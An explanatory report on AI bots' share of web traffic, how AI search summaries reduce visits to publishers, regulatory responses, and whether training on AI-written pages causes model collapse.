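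HUMAN Security's figure of 67.5 percent for training crawlers is probably too high. In its breakdown of AI traffic by bot, ChatGPT-User has 31.8 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the "AI scraper" group. The training group can reach 67.5 percent only if it contains almost every other bot, including OAI-SearchBot, which has 19.5 percent. But Cloudflare describes OAI-SearchBot as a crawler for ChatGPT's search feature. The three largest bots that do collect training data, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and ClaudeBot, add up to 44.5 percent.

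The mix of AI traffic also depends on the network. ChatGPT-User was the busiest AI bot of the year on HUMAN Security's network, while training crawlers at their peak made 32 times as many requests as all user-action bots combined on Cloudflare's. HUMAN Security found that 62.5 percent of training crawler traffic went to retailers, while Weiss puts shopping sites at 31.1 percent of AI crawling on Cloudflare's network. HUMAN Security acknowledges that its data don't represent the whole internet.

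### How companies identify bots

The simplest way to identify an AI bot is by the name, such as GPTBot, in its user agent, a line of text normally sent with each request. But anyone can put a false name there. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of the requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. The senders probably used those names because many sites let well-known AI bots through.

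A second clue is the network address. A request labeled as Googlebot should come from an address that belongs to Google. Cloudflare verifies bots by checking their address or a cryptographic signature that only the real operator can produce.

Bots designed to pass as people don't identify themselves honestly, so companies also look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor moves through a site. Cloudflare uses fixed rules for the obvious cases and a machine-learning model for most of the rest. Together they give each request a score from 1 to 99. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* explains that Radar counts scores below 30 as bots and all others as human. The 57.5 percent is the share of requests that scored below 30, and it would change with a different cut-off.

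Detection systems can mistake bots for humans and humans for bots. Thales reports that 41 percent of bot attacks posed as the Chrome browser, and an agent that controls a real browser can look just like its user. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7 to 15 percent of real traffic. If bots really made 50 of every 100 requests, a system that flagged 10 percent of human requests and missed 2 percent of bot requests would put the bot share at 54 percent. With the two error rates swapped, it would put the share at 46 percent. Errors of this size can make bot traffic appear to have overtaken human traffic when it hasn't, or hide that it has.

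Thales and HUMAN Security, like Cloudflare, sell protection from bots. Fortune wrote in 2025 that cybersecurity firms "may be talking their book", meaning their warnings help their sales. No independent organization sees enough traffic to check their counts.

### From requests to pages

Gizmodo's conclusion that new websites are "more than 50% AI-consumed" also turns a share of requests into a share of pages.

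Bots' share of web traffic does not show what share of pages they visit. If a crawler fetches each of 100 new pages once and people open one of those pages 900 times, bots make only 10 percent of the requests but visit every page, and 99 of the pages have no human visitors. If people instead open each page once and a price-checking bot requests one page 900 times, bots make 90 percent of the requests but visit only one page.

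A direct measurement would follow a sample of new pages and record which AI bots fetched each one. The closest available figure is from Weiss, who reports that Googlebot crawled roughly 8 percent of the addresses in a sample from Cloudflare's network. Googlebot reached about 1.76 times as many addresses as GPTBot and 1.7 times as many as ClaudeBot, which implies that those two each reached between 4 and 5 percent. Together, the three crawlers reached between 8 and 17 percent, depending on how much they overlapped. The sample includes both old and new addresses, and the share would grow over a longer period, but the figures show how much a crawler's share of pages can differ from the bots' share of requests.

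### One question, twenty pages

Bot traffic can rise even if just as many people want information. A person looking up an answer might open two pages, while an AI system might fetch 20 to answer the same question. The figure of 20 is realistic, since IBM's Sandi Besen mentions about 20 searches for one request to a research agent.

Suppose people have 110 questions. They look up 100 themselves, opening 200 pages, and give the other 10 to an AI system, which also fetches 200 pages. Half of the traffic is then non-human, although people gave the AI system only 9 percent of their questions. If they gave it all 110, it would fetch 2,200 pages at the same rate and human traffic would fall to zero, even though people were still asking the same questions.

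Prince uses a more extreme example, in which a shopper visits five sites and an agent visits 5,000. In that case, agents would account for half of the traffic once they handled about one purchase in a thousand.

Cloudflare found that traffic from ChatGPT-User followed a weekly pattern and fell between June and August, when many students and employees were on holiday, which suggests that people are behind these requests. Training crawlers, by contrast, fetch pages that nobody is waiting to read. For a website's owner, however, neither kind of bot replaces a visitor who might look at an ad or subscribe.

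### The "dead internet theory"

The dead internet theory is the idea that bots have replaced most human activity online. It is older than ChatGPT, and Osmonbekov traces it to internet forums of the 2010s. In its more conspiratorial versions, governments or companies use the bots to manipulate the public. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a milder version, a prediction that AI agents interacting with each other will one day make up almost all web activity.

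In July 2026, Osmonbekov wrote that the dead internet theory had become "a measurable fact". The Next Web's *Dead internet theory becomes measurable fact as AI agents flood the web* repeated the phrase and added that Cloudflare, Thales and HUMAN Security had all confirmed a bot majority. However, the HUMAN Security figure in that article is the growth rate of agent traffic, which can't show whether bots are the majority.

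Traffic data can test only one part of the theory, whether programs make most of the requests, and they do for HTML pages on Cloudflare's network. But most of these bots, such as search crawlers, read pages without posting anything, so a site can have mostly bot visitors even if people wrote every word on it. To find out who writes the web, researchers have to examine the pages themselves, and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 24 percent for longer pages is well short of a majority. Social media platforms could use their account data to determine better than Cloudflare can whether people there are mostly talking to bots, though none of these counts can show that anyone planned the result.

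Prince himself rejects the theory. According to InfoCom, he thinks AI will allow more people to create content. Thubron objects that requests don't measure attention or time. A person reading an article makes a single HTML request, while a crawler can request thousands of pages in the same time.

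## When people get answers from AI instead of opening pages

Even if bots make most of the requests on the web, websites can still have as many human readers as before. Sites lose readers when people get answers from an AI system instead of opening pages. The best evidence that this is happening comes from Google Search.

### How an answer replaces a visit

Google's AI Overviews are summaries, written by a language model, that usually appear above the ordinary links on a results page. They became a default part of Google Search in the US in May 2024. AI Mode is a separate, chat-like version of the search engine where people can ask follow-up questions. ChatGPT and other chatbots can also search the web.

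These systems generally search for pages relevant to the question, retrieve text from some of them, and pass it to a language model, which writes an answer with links to some of the sources. This is called grounding, because the model draws on current pages as well as its training. Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* explains that Google grounds its models with FastSearch, a system that uses the company's own ranking signals.

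In an ordinary search, people usually have to open a page to get its information. When an AI system answers using the page's contents, the visit becomes optional. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg can read "ten minutes" and leave without seeing the ads on the recipe site that supplied the answer.

### An experiment with hidden summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of the summaries with a randomized experiment. In January and February 2026, they had 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95 percent of people in both groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 had to use AI Mode for all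 their searches.

The researchers counted clicks to other websites, excluding ads:

| Type of search | Clicks per search with AI Overviews | Clicks per search with AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overview triggered | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| – at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| – lower on the page | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No AI Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

About 42 percent of searches triggered an AI Overview. On those searches, the summaries reduced clicks by 38 percent and raised the share of searches without a click to another site from 54 to 72 percent. On the other searches, where the extension had nothing to remove, the two groups behaved almost identically. The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page. But Google decides where to put them, so the searches with a summary further down may be ones where people want to visit a website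 anyway.

Across all searches, clicks were about 19 percent lower with AI Overviews (0.52 compared with 0.64). People who saw the summaries didn't search noticeably more, so extra searches didn't make up for the lost clicks. They were also no more satisfied with Google than people who didn't see the summaries.

This is strong evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from a preliminary paper about desktop users who take part in paid online studies. The effect may differ on phones, where an AI Overview may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

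### Other measurements of clicks

An earlier Pew study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18 percent of the searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session 26 percent of the time after seeing an overview, compared with 16 percent when there was none.

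People ask different questions in the searches that produce summaries, so the Pew comparison can't prove that the summaries caused the difference. The difference did remain when the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the searches. The researchers reconstructed the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page when they searched in March.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the effect on a single site, Wikipedia. They compared about 500,000 English articles with the German versions of the same articles, because Google had introduced AI Overviews in the US but not yet in Germany. Average monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 to 3,559 per English article after May 2024, and from 624 to 557 per German one. The estimated effect is the English change relative to the German change:

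(3,559 / 4,222) / (557 / 624) ≈ 0.945

English articles lost about 5.5 percent of their search visits relative to German ones, and 4.8 percent relative to French ones. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a fall of about 15 percent for Wikipedia, probably from an earlier version of the study.

The effect is smaller than in the experiment partly because only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US. If American readers accounted for the entire loss, their visits from search would have fallen by 12 to 14 percent. AI Overviews also reached other countries during 2024, so the loss among Americans may have been somewhat smaller.

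*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) examines browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to another website from 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. But many ChatGPT sessions, such as those where someone wants help with a cover letter, aren't searches, so a session that didn't lead to a visit doesn't necessarily mean that a website lost a reader.

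Chatbots can also reduce visits by replacing ordinary searches. Households that started using ChatGPT regularly made about 39 percent fewer searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo 20 to 30 weeks later, but they chose when to start, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time. A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. Shi and colleagues found no clear overall change in ordinary searches among households that gained access, though households that had searched little before made 36 percent fewer. ChatGPT has grown a lot since then, and in November 2026 OpenAI put its search volume at one-fifth of Google's.

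The newest figures for Google as a whole come from the marketing research company SparkToro. According to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026), 68 percent of American Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026, up from 60.5 percent in 2024. The rise fits the experiment, but it also reflects Google's other changes over those two years.

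### The 75 percent who stayed in AI Mode

In July 2026, The New York Times cited a finding that 75 percent of people who use AI Mode don't go on to the web. Gizmodo repeated it in the article that also contained the 35 percent claim. The figure comes from the marketing newsletter Growth Memo, where *What Our AI Mode User Behavior Study Reveals* (Indig and Johnson, 2025) described a test with 37 American adults. Each person got seven tasks, such as choosing between two sleep trackers, and had to use AI Mode for all of them. The person never left AI Mode in roughly three-quarters of about 250 sessions, so the 75 percent is a share of sessions rather than people.

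A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the participants were given "forced, unnatural tasks" and that the queries were not representative. Both criticisms are fair. Two of the seven tasks told people to put a product in a shopping cart on another website, and those two accounted for two-thirds of all outside clicks. If everyone had left AI Mode for those two tasks and nobody had left for the other five, 71 percent of sessions would have stayed within it. The result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. But instructions to leave can only have increased the number of exits, so this flaw doesn't exaggerate how often people stay in AI Mode.

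The experiment by Agarwal and Sen is a better guide because people asked their own questions. In the AI Mode group, 70 percent of searches ended without an outside click, compared with 60 percent in the ordinary Google group. Many participants in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways around the extension, so the researchers treat the result as exploratory. It still suggests that the Growth Memo figure is roughly right, and that much of it isn't specific to AI Mode, since most ordinary searches also end without an outside click.

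### Google's claim that traffic remains strong

Google disputes that its AI features are taking traffic away from websites. In an August 2025 blog post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, described total clicks to websites as "relatively stable year-over-year". In July 2026, Google executive Nick Fox said the AI features alone were sending billions of clicks to websites every week, according to PPC Land's *Google touts billions of weekly AI search clicks*.

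Both statements can be true even if AI Overviews reduce visits. If the number of searches grows by 25 percent and clicks per search fall by 20 percent, Google's total clicks stay the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), although websites would have received more visits without the summaries. The total can also stay the same while newspapers lose visits and other sites gain them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments in Reddit communities after AI Overviews arrived.

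Google says the features lead people to ask more questions. The experiment found no such effect over two weeks, but people might change their habits over a longer period.

Until 1 December 2026, Google's reports to site owners combined clicks from AI features with ordinary search clicks. Google now lists the two separately for sites worldwide, according to *Google yayıncıların emeğini yapay zeka özetlerinde kullanıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Takvim.

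### The argument that the open web can't survive

Gizmodo warns that the business model of a free and open web may become unsustainable. The argument is that websites depend on ads shown to people, AI answers reduce human visits, bots don't respond to ads, and no other income will replace the lost ad revenue, so fewer people will be paid to write.

Advertising pays for much free news and reference material, and some of these sites have little other income. The music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its ad revenue, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. But plenty of the open web doesn't depend on ads. Wikipedia relies on donations, and a heating contractor's site pays for itself when someone books a repair, even if the customer first read about the firm in an AI answer.

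There is strong evidence that sites are getting fewer visits, but the size of the loss depends on how much a site relies on search. If half of a site's visits come from Google and AI Overviews remove 19 percent of those, the site loses about 10 percent of its visits. That could wipe out a thin profit margin, but it is much smaller than the collapse some publishers describe. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* cites a survey of premium publishers whose visits from Google fell by a median of 10 percent over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier.

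The largest drops in search traffic are harder to attribute to AI. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. But AI Overviews didn't exist for the first two years of that period.

The claim that bots don't respond to ads is mostly right for now. A crawler that copies an article won't buy the products advertised next to it. AI agents might, and the PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov that they are a new category of customer. He also said that agents can't take full part in the online economy until someone solves the problems of payment and liability. Even then, the income would go mainly to shops, because an agent that reads the news for its user has no reason to look at ads.

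The most uncertain part is whether other income can replace advertising. Newspapers can sell subscriptions, but many subscribers first find a paper through search. Chatbots send some visitors, but ad-supported sites' share of ChatGPT's referrals is 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while subscription sites get a larger share. All AI platforms together accounted for only about 0.24 percent of internet traffic in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal.

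Some AI companies pay some publishers for their content. The European Publishers Council, an industry group, says that Google has largely avoided such deals, according to Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a total for licensing income that could be compared with the advertising losses.

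There is little sign so far of a general fall in paid writing. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that editorial jobs made up a growing share of new job postings at news publishers. But their main analysis stops in May 2024, when AI Overviews had just launched, and a share can grow while the total number of jobs shrinks.

The argument is therefore most convincing for ad-funded sites that answer factual questions. It is much weaker for the open web as a whole.

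### Blocking AI crawlers or charging them

Starting in mid-2023, about 75 percent of the top news publishers in Zhao and Berman's study used their robots.txt files to ask AI companies not to crawl their sites. In the six weeks after large publishers did this, their total visits fell by about 7 percent compared with publishers that hadn't. Part of that decline could be lost bot traffic, but a panel of human users showed a similar, less certain decline.

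The researchers' main explanation is that chatbots mentioned these publishers less, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The effect seems large for 2023, when chatbots had far fewer users and sent hardly any visitors to news sites. Publishers also chose when to block, and those that expected to lose readers may have blocked first. There is no evidence that blocking brought readers back, and some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024.

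Cloudflare wants AI companies to pay publishers for the pages they crawl. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Cloudflare had given AI companies until September to pay or lose access to pages with ads. In such a system, a payment gateway responds to a crawler's request with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. By early December, no figures appeared to be available on how many companies had paid or how much publishers had earned.

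Setting a price per request is difficult because a chatbot can use one request for many answers. Suppose a site earns $10 in advertising per 1,000 human visits, or one cent per visit. If a chatbot fetches an article once, uses it in 1,000 answers, and 100 of those users would otherwise have opened the page, the site loses $1. A charge of one cent per request would recover 1 percent of that loss. If the chatbot instead fetches the page for every answer, the same charge brings in $10, ten times the loss.

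Google is a special case because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI. A publisher that blocks it to stay out of AI Overviews also disappears from ordinary search results, and few publishers can do without the visitors those results bring.

### What regulators have done about search summaries

The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their content in generative AI. Radsch (2026), in *UK Regulator Staunches Google’s AI Content Grab*, notes that Google can't lower a publisher's ranking in ordinary search for opting out and must credit publishers with clear links in AI answers.

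Most of these obligations took effect on 3 December 2026. Controls for individual pages are due in March 2027, according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*. Google had already begun testing an opt-out switch on the day of the decision and said it would offer the switch worldwide.

Opting out may not help a single newspaper much, because Google can write the summary from other sources and still place it above the newspaper's link. In the experiment, clicks rose when the whole summary disappeared, and one publisher can't make that happen. The newspaper would lose few clicks by opting out, since people rarely click on cited sources, but it probably wouldn't gain many unless many competitors opted out too.

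The UK rules don't require Google to pay publishers. The regulator, the CMA, said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see how the first measures worked before deciding whether to act on fair terms for publishers.

Turkey has gone further on payment. On 8 October 2026, its competition authority ordered Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews and AI Mode while staying in search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* that the order also requires non-discriminatory terms that reflect the value of the content. Google had introduced an opt-out in Turkey in August, but the authority doubted that publishers who didn't use it had made a free choice, according to *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026), an article by the law firm BASEAK. The order is an interim measure, and the investigation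 continues.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. In summer 2026 it asked publishers whether Google's opt-out was useful, as Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. Five French publishers' groups submitted further evidence in October. Fines can reach 10 percent of Google's global annual revenue. The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision by early December 2026. A separate €460 million fine against Google, reported in September, concerns how it ranks its own services and doesn't cover AI Overviews.

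In antitrust proceedings against Google, US courts have acknowledged harm to publishers, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Agarwal and Sen also cite a law review article by Madhavi Singh and the economist Fiona Scott Morton that explains how a monopoly case over AI Overviews could work.

### Do publishers turn to cheaper pages?

If publishers earn less from visits, they might replace writers with AI, and AI answers would help fill the web with AI-written pages. For example, suppose an article costs $100 to write and attracts 12,000 visits, which earn $120 at $10 per 1,000. If visits fall by 19 percent, the article earns about $97, which is less than it cost. A generated page that costs $1 and attracts 1,000 visits would still make a profit of about $7 after the same fall.

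AI Overviews may also give publishers a reason to use less AI-written text. They can most easily replace generic explanations, which are also what publishers can generate with a model at little cost. Publishers may do better with interviews, pictures or interactive features that a summary can't reproduce.

Up to May 2024, large news publishers seem to have taken this second route. Zhao and Berman found no sign that these publishers were putting out more text. Compared with retail websites, the publishers' pages gained 68 percent more interactive elements and 50 percent more advertising and tracking components. We can infer little from this about how publishers reacted to AI Overviews, which had barely launched, or about smaller sites with less money to invest.

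Russell and colleagues' finding that AI use is more common at small newspapers than at large ones is consistent with financial pressure. But small papers have had money problems for decades, and the study didn't compare AI use with lost search traffic. Researchers could test for a link directly by tracking the same publishers from before May 2024 and checking whether those that lost the most visits from Google later published the most AI text. The necessary traffic estimates, archived articles and detectors already exist, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

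## Training AI models on pages that AI wrote

Developers train new language models on webpages, so text written by one model can become training data for another. Some researchers fear that this will gradually make models worse, a decline they call model collapse. How much AI text a new model learns from depends partly on how developers process the pages they collect before training.

### From a crawl to a training set

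Common Crawl's archive probably contains over 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Developers typically train a model on 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, so they can discard most of what the crawler finds.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes how one team prepared pages that Common Crawl had collected up to October 2025. The team extracted each page's main text, blocked known malicious domains, and kept only pages that a program confidently identified as English or Chinese. It filtered out repetitive text and removed near-identical copies, then used two small language models to filter the remaining pages by quality.

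Developers then mix the web text with other sources. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, webpages supplied 76.1 percent of the 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of training. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6 percent and computer code 6.9 percent, and the rest was mostly mathematics. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers started with 9.67 billion web documents and used at most 3.15 billion of them.

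AI-written pages enter the training data through the crawl, and none of these steps checks who wrote a page. Removing duplicates catches a spam article copied to a thousand domains, but misses it if a model words each version differently. Quality filters may even favour AI text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia, which any chatbot can do, can raise its score from such a filter.

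Some site owners use a program called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one such page ended up in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. FineWeb's language filter had rated the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filtering, it removed 97 percent of the maze pages, but fluent chatbot text is much harder to filter out.

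People can remove some AI-written text by hand. The creators of a South Slavic web text collection inspected the most frequent domains and removed about 1 percent of the texts collected in 2021 and 2022. They removed 15 times as much from the 2024 crawl, probably because of text generators, according to *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026).

Developers could also run a detector on every page. Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 pages a second with the open Pangram model. At that speed, one machine would need more than three years to check 3.15 billion pages, but a thousand could do it in under two days. But this detector also flags many human-written pages, especially bilingual ones. It is unclear how many developers do anything like this. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists data cleaning, watermarking (hiding a recognizable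 pattern in a model's output) and "in some cases, blissful ignorance" among the current approaches.

### How rare things disappear

A language model learns from a limited sample of text which words are likely to follow others. Anything rare in the sample can be missing from the text the model writes, and a later model trained only on that text can't recover it.

Suppose that 100 webpages describe what people eat for breakfast. Toast appears on 90, porridge on 9 and kedgeree (a dish of rice and smoked fish) on 1. A very simple model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new pages by drawing from them at random. The chance that none of the new pages mentions kedgeree is

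0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

If that happens, the next model gives kedgeree a probability of zero, and it never comes back. If the new pages mention it once, it faces the same risk in the next round. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53 percent after two rounds and 84 percent after ten. Porridge is safe at first, but its share also drifts at random, and after enough rounds only one breakfast will be left.

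In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. The breakfast example includes only sampling error. Real models also make errors because they are too simple to represent the data fully or because the training method doesn't find the best solution. These errors can also add up over generations.

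### The experiment behind the warning

Shumailov and colleagues' paper in *Nature* made the idea widely known. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into passages of 64 tokens and had the model continue each one for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next generation of the model, and so on. They repeated each experiment five times.

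When the researchers kept none of the original articles, the models became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, and their output deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers instead mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data at every generation, performance declined only slightly.

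The experiment shows that collapse can happen, but its main version discards all human writing each time a new model is trained, which developers don't do. The paper warns against "indiscriminate" use of generated text and considers what would happen if such text made up most of the training data.

### Adding data instead of replacing it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding generated text to the human text instead of replacing it. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. In one version, the next model learned only from the new stories. In the other, it learned from the original stories and all the generated ones.

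The models' error on test stories rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but stayed the same or fell with accumulation. The larger size of the accumulated dataset doesn't fully explain the difference, because later models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers gave them equally large datasets of purely generated stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so the experiment compares AI text with text from models trained on AI text.

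In the breakfast example, accumulation keeps the original mention of kedgeree in the collection. After one round, at least one of the 200 pages mentions kedgeree. The share of pages that mention it can shrink but can't reach zero.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If each generation replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten it is ten times as large as for the first model. If data accumulate, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, because its data are a shrinking part of the total:

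1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

In the simplest case, the error therefore never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

That is still worse than 1. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can perform worse than one trained only on real data, even if its error has a limit. Accumulation also worked less well for images. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test with pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Earlier, in *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet* (2023), Martínez, Hernández and colleagues trained a simple image model on pictures of flowers. They kept all the original pictures and doubled the collection each time by adding generated ones. By the fourth generation, the model couldn't produce a decent flower.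 But they had only about a thousand original pictures, so this result may not apply to models that learn from billions of pages.

### What researchers mean by collapse

Part of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight. Some researchers require error to rise catastrophically or without limit, while others count any increase. Some look for a loss of variety or of rare cases, or for output that has no basis in the original data. In the remaining definitions, different types of data blur together, or the amount that models improve with more data changes.

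These differences can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely if developers keep human data and continue to improve their filtering. They calculate that the time until only one option is left, in a simple model like the breakfast example, grows in proportion to the amount of data. By that calculation, developers using all the public text on the web could train trillions of models before that happened. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

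They do expect some rare material to disappear, and adding more data does less to prevent this loss. A village custom recorded on a single page is rare no matter how many billions of other pages a crawl contains. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that communities with little text online would be affected most, because their languages and customs make up the rare cases in a training set.

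### Experiments with realistic mixtures

More recent experiments mix human and AI text in proportions that developers might use. Most use synthetic data, which is text that developers generate to train a model.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares training sets with 0, 33, 67 and 100 percent synthetic text, then tests finer steps to find the best proportion. When the synthetic text was high-quality rewrites of webpages, models predicted test texts best after training on about 30 percent rewrites and 70 percent Common Crawl text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) also reports that filtered webpages mixed with AI rewrites worked better than the filtered webpages alone, but rewrites alone did worse than the best original pages. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the best share of synthetic text was about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers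 adjusted in training) and 25 percent for one with 6 billion.

*Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that models with up to 12 billion parameters stayed within 3 percent of their normal performance when up to 20 percent of their training data was synthetic. Above 30 percent, performance fell by 8 to 15 percent, with the largest losses in mathematics and programming. Larger models tolerated about twice as much synthetic text as smaller ones.

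The mixture of about 30 percent rewrites and 70 percent Common Crawl text has the share of AI text closest to the web's, since Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a third of longer English pages are AI-written. But the kind of AI text differs, because the researchers made their rewrites to be good training material, whereas a heating contractor publishes chatbot text to attract customers. A closer test would train one model on a recent crawl without the pages that a detector flags as AI-written, and another on the same crawl without an equal number of random pages.

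### From 35 percent of new pages to worse models

Anyone who predicts that models will degrade because 35 percent of new pages are AI-written has to assume that training data contain about as much AI text as new pages do, that filters let it through, that it harms the models, and that the harm grows with each generation.

The assumption about training data is the easiest to check. A crawl contains old pages as well as new ones, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 23.6 percent of all longer pages in August 2026. Developers can also use earlier crawls. In their data, the AI-written share was about 2 percent or less until early 2023, averaged about 6 percent over the next two years, and averaged about 17 percent from then until August 2026. If a developer took the same number of pages from every crawl since January 2019, about 6 percent of them would be AI-written. Removing duplicates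 would raise this figure, because the same old pages appear in many crawls.

Other sources dilute the AI text further. If webpages supply 76 percent of the training data, as they did for Olmo 3, and 24 percent of that webpage text is AI-written, then AI-written webpages make up about 18 percent of all the training data. With the mix of older crawls, they make up about 5 percent. Both figures are below the level at which the least encouraging experiment found serious harm. The share will rise if developers keep needing more text and have already used the older pages.

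We know much less about how filtering changes the share of AI text. Filtering probably removes the worst machine-written pages, but if quality filters give higher scores to a chatbot's style, the filtered data could have a higher share of AI text than the original crawl. Researchers could check by running the same detector on a dataset before and after filtering.

In the experiments with synthetic data, some AI text improved the models, so it is not always harmful. However, developers who make synthetic data choose good source pages, control the instructions and can discard bad results, and nobody does this for the web as a whole. Schaeffer and colleagues note that AI text online should improve as models do, but better prose can still contain invented facts.

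The last assumption, that harm builds up, depends on who writes the text. In the classic experiments, each model learns from the one before it, but the web contains text from many models and new writing by people. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other. In its mathematical framework, a model can avoid collapse even if all its data come from another model, as long as that model learned from stable sources. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also concludes that a variety of models helps. But a few companies produce the most popular chatbots and train them on much of the same web, so the chatbots' mistakes may overlap. AI-written pages already resemble each other more than other pages do.

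The 35 percent figure is a reason to monitor training data, but it doesn't show that models will degrade. Models are more likely to gradually lose rare knowledge and unusual ways of writing than to break down generally, and standard tests could miss this loss because they mostly cover common subjects.

Dolezal and colleagues write that their result turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into "an empirical concern", and that future models will inevitably learn from less varied data. They trained no models, so their evidence covers the data developers may collect but not its effect on a model. They expect little effect on the later stages of training, which mostly use newly generated data or practice tasks. They also leave open whether collapse occurs when the text comes from many different models.

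Visokay and colleagues are more cautious, saying that the effect on model collapse depends on how developers weight web text in training. In the extreme case, they expect that future models would write less like people and more like earlier models.

### AI-written pages in AI answers

AI-written pages can also influence AI systems that weren't trained on them. A chatbot that searches the web can use a page as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

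The 16 percent of AI-generated sources in *Synthetic Sources?* is the overall figure for four chatbots. The share was 27.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. Most of the websites with AI-generated sources had only one in the sample, so blocking the few websites with the most would achieve little. One of the more frequent sources was factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so a chatbot that cites it is citing another AI system's answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

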